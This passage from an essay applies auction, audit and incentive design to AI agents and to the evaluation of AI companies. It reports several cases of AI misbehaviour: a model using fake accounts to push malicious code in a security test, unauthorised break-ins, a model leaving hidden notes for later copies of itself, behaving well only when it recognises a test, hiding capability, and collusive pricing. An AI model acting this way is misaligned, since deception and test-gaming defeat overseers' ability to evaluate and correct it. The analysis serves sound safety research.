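The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would have won business despite the repeat readings. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

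### AI companies and their evaluators

AI companies also choose many of the people who check them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review.

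The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR (2026) had also said in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Unlike the Gujarat audits, which reported results just under the limit, both reviews criticized the report they examined.

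An evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if it needs the company's permission to do another evaluation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Working with several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

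The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold Anthropic's shares or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require redactions.

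Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risks had been low, but also gave the company the unwelcome finding that its models had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

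Preparing for an outside audit can uncover problems before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' security tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth case in records the search had missed.

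To copy the Gujarat reform, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign evaluators at random. Random assignment would add little at first, because few organisations can assess the most capable models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because their findings are harder to check. A regulator can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Repeat checks could start with plain facts, such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

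### Threats that nobody expects the designer to carry out

Detection doesn't deter anyone who expects to escape punishment. During the Dutch auction, Telfort sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue. The letter accused Versatel of bidding only to raise its competitors' costs or to get access to their networks. Although it was clear who had made the threat, the government didn't investigate.

Suppose a seller expects another €500 million from further bidding, but excluding a cheating bidder would end the auction, as it would have in the Netherlands. Enforcing the rule would then cost the seller €500 million, and the bidders know it. A fine would let the auction continue, but Klemperer thought it might have taken fines of hundreds of millions or even billions to deter misconduct in some of these sales.

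A seller can make a penalty more credible by taking the money in advance. Britain required deposits of £50 million from bidders in its 2000 auction, rising to £100 million once any licence reached £400 million. But the cheapest licence sold for about £4 billion. It was lucky that all the winners paid, because one who came to think its licence was worth 3% less than that price would have saved £120 million by defaulting and lost only £100 million. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the team of economists advising the government, called this the main flaw in the auction (*The Biggest Auction Ever*, 2002). They had proposed deposits that kept rising with the bids.

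The format of an auction can also make it easier to penalize bidders. An open auction always reaches a stage with only one more bidder than there are items for sale, when excluding anyone would end the sale. Klemperer's sealed final round avoids that stage.

Small penalties are more credible threats than large ones. Kiesling notes in Knowledge Problem that electricity markets like the Olympic Peninsula's build graduated penalties into their payments, so the operator can discourage strategic bidding without expelling anyone. A marketplace that earns a third of its fees from one company's AI agents is unlikely to ban them all, but it could withhold payment for a single job.

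### Trying out the rules

Designers have less to punish if they find loopholes before participants do. Britain's advisers started work almost three years before the auction. They expected to sell only four licences, so they planned an Anglo-Dutch auction and tested it in a laboratory with paid volunteers as bidders.

The design looked hopelessly inefficient in the first trials. The volunteers received a flat fee plus a share of the profit they made for their imaginary company. When the researchers doubled that share, so that people left with £50 on average, the total value of the licences to the winners came within 2% or 3% of the maximum. The first trials had paid people too little to concentrate, and the advisers could have mistaken the results for strong evidence against a workable design.

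The advisers never used it, because engineers found room for a fifth licence. That was enough to attract newcomers, so the advisers switched to a simpler open auction. Testing still helped. Officials who played the bidders came to trust the economists' advice, after equations had not convinced them. When Vodafone tried to buy the owner of Orange, a rival bidder, simulations suggested that letting both bid under one owner would do almost no harm. All the economic consulting cost less than £120,000, and the auction raised £22.5 billion.

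A laboratory trial can test only the situations somebody thought to include. A prospective bidder paid for its own experiments, in which the Anglo-Dutch format did not necessarily attract more bidders. Binmore and Klemperer replied that entry was fairly easy under any format in those experiments.

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents has an advantage over Britain's advisers, because it can test its rules on the models that will take part. It could run thousands of simulations with them before real money changed hands. The British trials suggest that the agents must also try hard in these tests, so the operator should tell some of them to look for loopholes. It should also give those agents what a real cheat would have, such as a second account or a partner with the same owner.

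The trial results would soon go out of date. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini charged far more than sellers running on DeepSeek's small model under the same rules, so an operator needs to repeat the trials whenever a new model arrives.

### Models that recognise a test

In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI model can similarly behave well when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of real jobs and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will cheat in only 2% of all tests. An evaluator who doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises can't work out the real rate from that result.

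Penalties also fail to deter cheating when an agent can recognize which jobs will be checked. Suppose an operator secretly checks 5% of jobs and imposes a penalty of 2,500 for cheating that gains the agent 100. If the agent can't tell which jobs the operator will check, the average penalty for cheating is 125, which is more than the gain. If it can tell, it will behave well in those jobs and cheat in the others, where no penalty is large enough because the chance of detection is zero.

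Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to tell when they do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

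The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a model that takes real systems for a simulation may do damage that it would otherwise avoid. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real.

An operator can avoid some of this by checking a random sample of finished real jobs. The agent has no test to recognise, because it did the work before anyone chose which jobs to check. But these checks catch cheating only after it has happened, so they suit jobs where the operator can undo the damage or recover the money.

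### Changing the rules or keeping them

Testing will not find every loophole, so a designer needs a way to change the rules later. Kiesling criticises evaluating an AI system once and then leaving it to run. Electricity markets like the Olympic Peninsula's, by contrast, give someone the authority to revise the rules as conditions change. Britain's advisers abandoned a finished design when the facts changed, and the FCC altered its bidding rules after firms used them to send signals.

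But participants who expect a revision will plan for it. Suppose a company pays the provider of an AI agent $1 for each complaint it resolves above a target of 100 a day. The provider could resolve 120 at an extra cost of $10 a day, for a gain of $10 a day. But if the company responds by raising the target to 120 and drops providers that miss it, the provider gains $10 once and then loses $10 every day. It does better to stay at 100 and hide what its agent can do.

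Britain's advisers found a similar flaw in their own plans. Newcomers needed to use an established operator's network while they built their own, and at one point only one operator would agree to this, and only if it won a licence itself. The advisers therefore planned to let newcomers withdraw if that operator lost, and to auction their licences again. But the operator could then have lost on purpose and bought a licence cheaply in the second sale. The advisers solved this by giving the other established operators a chance to offer their networks if that operator lost. The others would probably have agreed, to keep a strong rival out. Two operators eventually offered access voluntarily, so the rule wasn't needed.

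Even the possibility of a rule change can affect how people bid. Klemperer reports a rumour that the six firms, which split Austria's licences evenly, kept bidding only long enough to look competitive and to make the government less likely to change the rules. If the rumour is true, the threat prolonged the bidding briefly but raised very little revenue.

A designer can reduce this problem by announcing in advance what may change and when. During the British auction, the government lowered the minimum increase for a new bid from 5% to 1.5%, largely to suit the bidders, but kept the main rules fixed. The company in the complaints example could likewise promise to keep its target for a year. The provider would then have a reason to improve early in the year, though a weaker one near the end. The designer can still close loopholes without notice, because doing so takes little from honest participants.

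Who can change the rules also matters. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews such reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company's safety policy no longer contains any firm commitments and requires outside review only "in certain circumstances". Thresholds need updating as people learn more about the risks, but when a company sets them for its own models, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or avoids an inconvenient result. In the British auction, bidders could ask for a smaller minimum increase, but the government made the decision.

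## How AI agents differ from firms and workers

Every bidder in the British auction was a company with assets, a reputation and plans for the following year. Auctioneers, regulators and employers can usually count on the firms and workers they deal with to have something similar. AI agents lack some of these, which weakens several of the repairs, but a designer can also do things with AI agents that no employer can do with people.

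### Participants that can disappear

Reputation keeps people honest because a good one is slow to build and a bad one is hard to escape. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies AI agents that can cheat, abandon their name and start again under another. Suppose buyers pay a trusted seller £10 a week more than a new one, and a new seller needs five weeks of honest work to earn their trust. An AI agent that restarts loses £50, so it profits from any cheat worth more than £50. A shopkeeper who can't change identity loses £520 a year for as long as the shop stays open.

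An owner can also run several copies of an agent at once and keep a trusted one in reserve, which further reduces the loss from starting again. A marketplace could respond by limiting each agent to jobs worth less than that loss.

Public records help only if agents can't alter them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a model in which participants can manipulate their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if participants stay in the market for a long time, but sometimes survives if they stay for a medium length of time.

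Developers can also erase an AI agent's memory, whereas a firm usually remembers who undercut it last year. Erasing memory can help the designer, because sellers can't punish a price cut they don't remember, but it also prevents agents from learning from past fines. Some information may survive a reset. In one safety test, Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself when it expected to lose its memory.

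Copying an AI agent also separates skill, duties, pay and liability, which a human contract keeps together. When a firm hires a plumber, the person who owes the work also receives the pay and is liable for a flood. In one version of Gurney's simulation, a copy inherited the original's duties but not its money. Such a copy couldn't compensate a customer for bad work, so the customer would have to pursue the original. This problem never arose in the simulation because every task succeeded.

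### Preferences that owners can choose

Employers largely have to accept people's preferences as they are, but the owner of an AI agent can choose some of its preferences, and may choose ones that are collectively harmful. Suppose two owners' agents are dividing £100, and each owner sets the least that their agent will accept. The agents can reach a deal if one minimum is £60 and the other is £40, but if both are £60, neither owner gets anything. People can make the same demands, but they often give way at the last minute, whereas an agent with a fixed instruction may not. Hadfield and Koh warn that letting owners choose their agents' preferences could lead to a race to the bottom.

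AI agents also have less reason than people to finish a negotiation quickly. Bargaining theory usually assumes that both sides want to finish because their time is valuable. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) points out that an AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start early and conduct many negotiations at once. This may get its owner a better price, but it also removes the natural limit on how many requests other people receive. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets those sites charge AI agents for each page the agents collect.

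Training can change an AI agent's preferences in ways nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers had trained to write code with security holes. When a user mentioned having trouble with their spouse, the model also suggested hiring an assassin. A designer has more control over an AI agent's objective than over a worker's, but that control is less precise.

### What the designer gains

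An AI agent doesn't necessarily dislike effort, as the partners in Holmstrom's model do, so its designer may not have to compensate it for working. Describing the job is harder, because a reward leaves things out just as an employment contract does, and an AI agent is less likely than a worker to fill the gaps with common sense.

Designers can also log what an AI agent does, whereas much of the theory of pay assumes that the employer can't see the work. But someone has to read the log, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* notes that checking every step can take a person longer than doing the job. A supervising model has a similar problem if it has the same limit on how much text it can read at once as each agent it supervises. If ten agents each fill that limit, the supervisor can read only a tenth of their work at a time. Logs also show what an agent did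 more reliably than why it did it.

Trials with AI agents are also cheaper and easier to repeat than trials with people. Hadfield and Koh add that researchers can give AI agents the same stakes in an experiment as in real use, which they can rarely afford to do with people.

Some AI agents could read one another's programs before acting. In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays otherwise. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program betrays him, and with the payoffs used earlier he gets at most 1, instead of the 3 each player gets when both cooperate.

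People can only promise to behave like this. The technique would help AI agents working on one project, but two sellers could also use it to keep prices high without having to punish each other. Language models are much harder to read than such short programs, so for now the technique suits simple software better.

### Whether AI agents pursue payoffs at all

Economic theory is of little use here if AI agents don't respond to payoffs, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes on subjects such as animals and public policy. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the models' stated preferences were very consistent. But their behaviour didn't fully match those preferences. Asking an agent about its preferences may therefore be a poor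 way to find out what will motivate it.

Language models also share some human habits. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that models, like people, refuse low offers, unless the models are instructed to act as pure maximisers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models are more consistent than people in gambling-like choices but give less weight to later rewards than people do. By the earlier formula for collusion, less patient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high.

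*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* replies that developers train AI agents to optimise, so a theory of optimisers should fit them better than it fits people. This is only partly convincing, because a model that has learned to get high scores from a grader may optimise very well and still ignore a marketplace's fees. Hadfield and Koh accept that AI agents are optimisers but say nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

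Pricing experiments are better evidence. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices rose steadily as the instructions gave more weight to future profit, as the theory predicts. But payoffs weren't the only influence on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes how Fish and colleagues planted worries about price wars in their agents' reasoning. Prices then rose, although the payoffs were the same.

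Some market results don't require clever participants. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss, and the market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, mostly because of its rules.

The theory therefore seems better at predicting which way a rule will change AI agents' behavior than by how much. A company can use it to predict that paying for each complaint closed will reward closing complaints without solving them. To find out how large a fine would stop this, the company should run a trial with the agents it plans to use.

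### The case for designing the market first

Researchers disagree about where a designer should start. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with the market, because its payment rule is also the reward from which trading agents learn. If an exchange pays for speed, agents trained there will become faster, and improving them without changing the exchange only intensifies the competition to be fastest.

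They tested their approach in a simulated market for contracts on the release of datasets. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for monitoring the news, for standing offers to trade and for reviewing how contracts should pay out. The sponsor also chose how to match orders. Choosing all four settings together, rather than each separately, raised a score for the whole market from 2.62 to 4.69 and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

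Some of that gain may have arisen because the researchers tuned the joint version for the score used in the comparison, but tuned each separate part for its own goal. They also did not find the interaction they had predicted between gathering evidence and reviewing payouts. Their narrower results are more persuasive. For example, paying the monitor for each report instead of for new evidence filled the record with repeats and raised the number of contracts settled wrongly from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

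The results also depended on who was trading. Matching orders in batches turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2 when simple programs played the other traders. When Claude models read the news and traded, batching still raised the market's score but no longer protected the slow traders. A rule that works with one set of participants may need retesting with another.

Chen and colleagues' strongest argument against improving the agents first is that better reasoning can destroy a market. Suppose used cars' values to their sellers are spread evenly between £0 and £10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, but only the sellers know which cars are good. At a price of £6,000, only cars worth less than that to their sellers are for sale. Those cars are worth £3,000 to their sellers on average, and so £4,500 to a buyer, who should expect to lose £1,500. Buyers should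 expect a loss at any other price too, so a buyer who works this out never buys, although a careless one would. More capable AI agents could therefore end the trade, unless the market adds something like inspections or warranties.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, also begin with the rules, but want designers to specify them mathematically. A designer could then prove, for example, that an exchange always respects its own order of priority and never leaves a matching buyer and seller waiting. Simulations can't prove this because they cover only some of the possible sequences of orders. But designers can learn little from such a proof about sniping or collusion, which depend on what participants decide to do. The approach would have caught the flaw in the software that paid California's traders to use dead power lines, if someone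 had thought to require that only working lines earn payments.

### The case for certifying agents first

Rules can't do much about sellers who keep prices high without an agreement, since shops have to post their prices. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, would therefore require AI agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. Their pricing agents, which ran on DeepSeek-R1, tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition in ways that another model couldn't detect from the agents' written reasoning.

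This would leave a court with high prices but no agreement, incriminating instruction or revealing thought. Riemer and colleagues would presume that such agents collude unless the firms using them show otherwise. They argue that competition between AI suppliers won't solve the problem, because a shop has an incentive to buy the agent that keeps prices high. They answer the objection that simulations exaggerate the danger by arguing that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable demand.

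The law has tolerated silent price-matching partly because people find it hard to sustain. If software can sustain it easily, there is a good case for treating price-matching by software differently. But any test of whether software can do this has to resemble the market, because the same model can price competitively against one set of rivals and collude with another, and may behave better when it recognises a test. Riemer and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that they can steer agents towards competition in general.

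*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed test may not be enough. In its hypothetical example, AI agents make extra restaurant reservations so that their users are sure of a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the result is empty tables and people who can't get in, even though every agent did what its user wanted. A test in which restaurants never change their policies would miss this, so Trivedi and colleagues want tests in which the other participants adapt.

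Chen and colleagues accept that certification can solve many problems and would keep existing rules wherever certified agents are enough. One result they cite even supports improving the agents first. In Anthropic's Project Swap, AI agents traded books for 201 people under fixed rules. On a scale based on the participants' own rankings, the outcomes averaged 0.55 out of a possible 0.89. About 85% of the shortfall came from the agents' imprecise idea of what their owners liked, so a better trading rule could have closed only a small part of the gap.

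Whether it is more useful to start with the agents or the rules probably depends on the failure. An exchange can end a speed race by trading in batches, which a single company's agent can't do by slowing down. A marketplace can't easily stop shops from matching one another's prices, but a firm can test its pricing agent before using it. An organisation that controls both the agents and the rules, as a company does with its own job queue, has little reason to change only one.

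### Mediating the choice of agent

A third proposal comes from Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They would intervene when owners decide which agents to use, before the agents meet. In their example, two owners need agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can add a tool that looks up market prices. These are the payoffs to the first and second owners:

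| | First owner: strong | First owner: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Second owner: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second owner: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second owner: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second owner: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first owner always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. They get 3.90 each, or 7.80 together, although both would be better off if they used strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both choose cheap models and their total rises to 8.47. The first owner gains 0.72 and the second loses 0.05, so the second would oppose the ban unless compensated.

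A mediator can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two owners must choose between plain language and a fixed format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first owner earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose the format, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any owner who chooses language when the other doesn't. That owner would then gain 6 instead of losing 2, so each owner does best by choosing language, whatever the other does. Both choose it, and the mediator pays nothing. This works only if the owners believe that the mediator would pay.

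Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining games between 13 language models. Without a mediator, the owners would settle on two Claude models. If the platform allowed only certain Gemini models, the owners' combined payoff would rise by about 11%. But the platform would have to exclude one old Gemini model, because allowing it could lead to a worse outcome than no mediation. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to owners who followed the advice, would raise the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a third of that gain.

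The calculation assumes that the platform knows how every pair of models will perform, and new models would soon make those figures obsolete. It also leaves out the models' prices. A platform that allows only one company's models gives that company a monopoly, and the company may also own the platform. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that a badly chosen intervention can do harm. Trivedi and colleagues are less hopeful about self-correction, because competition rewards cooperative behaviour mainly when participants meet repeatedly and can identify one another. AI agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or operate through shell companies.

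Mediators can also act between agents. In *CoopEval* (2026), a mediator publishes in advance what it would do in every situation. For example, it could cooperate on behalf of two agents if both let it decide for them, but if only one does, betray the other on that agent's behalf. This gives agents that can't read each other's programs much the same protection as Tennenholtz's identical programs. *CoopEval* lets the AI agents design the mediators and vote on which to use, so it also tests whether they can agree on rules.

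### Identity, liability and licences

Auctions, emissions markets and performance pay all depend on being able to identify the participants. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The state of Qin in ancient China imposed surnames partly so that it could collect taxes, and companies today have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents do not yet have an equivalent form of legal identity.

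One option is to link every agent to a person or company that is responsible for the agent's actions. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who only tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little. The other option is to let agents be sued themselves, which requires them to hold assets that a court can seize. That would restore the assumption that a participant has something to lose, as long as the owner can't withdraw the assets first. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for AI agents in fields such as law and finance, like those people need for some professions.

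Shahidi and colleagues focus on what platforms can do. A platform can require users to log in, but someone who loses an account can open another. Proof of personhood is stronger because it limits each person to one identity, without necessarily revealing who they are. One existing system scans a person's iris to check that they haven't registered before. The approach works only if most people join.

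They also expect AI agents to make some better rules practical. In a well-known method for matching workers to jobs, one side does best by reporting its preferences honestly, but people have to rank every option. Few people would rank a thousand jobs, but an AI agent could do it from a description of what its owner wants. This is one of the few cases where replacing people with AI agents makes an old theorem easier to use. It depends on how well the agent understands its owner's tastes, which was the main weakness in Project Swap.

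### Keeping agent markets apart from the human economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the links between markets of AI agents and the rest of the economy. They worry about events like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion in around 15 minutes. In their "sandbox economy", agents might pay one another in a separate currency, and regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money so that a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread.

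The currency could also make agent markets fairer. Each user would start with the same number of credits, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The aim is that no user would prefer someone else's resources and leftover credits to their own. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent would still bid better. Equal credits also give users more reason to create false identities, because a user with ten identities would start with ten times as many credits.

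Such a barrier can slow the movement of money, but it can't contain every failure. If a shop's agents stop ordering stock, its shelves will empty whatever currency the agents use. Limits on exchange also create a price difference worth exploiting, as California's price cap did. An owner who can't convert credits into dollars could tell an agent to buy a dataset with the credits, then sell the dataset outside for dollars.

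Tomašev and colleagues agree that a completely sealed agent market would be useless, since its purpose is to do things for people. They expect agent markets to become closely connected to the human economy by default, because no single company or government controls the number of links between the two. Each company gains by letting its own agents reach real customers, even if all companies would be safer with fewer connections.
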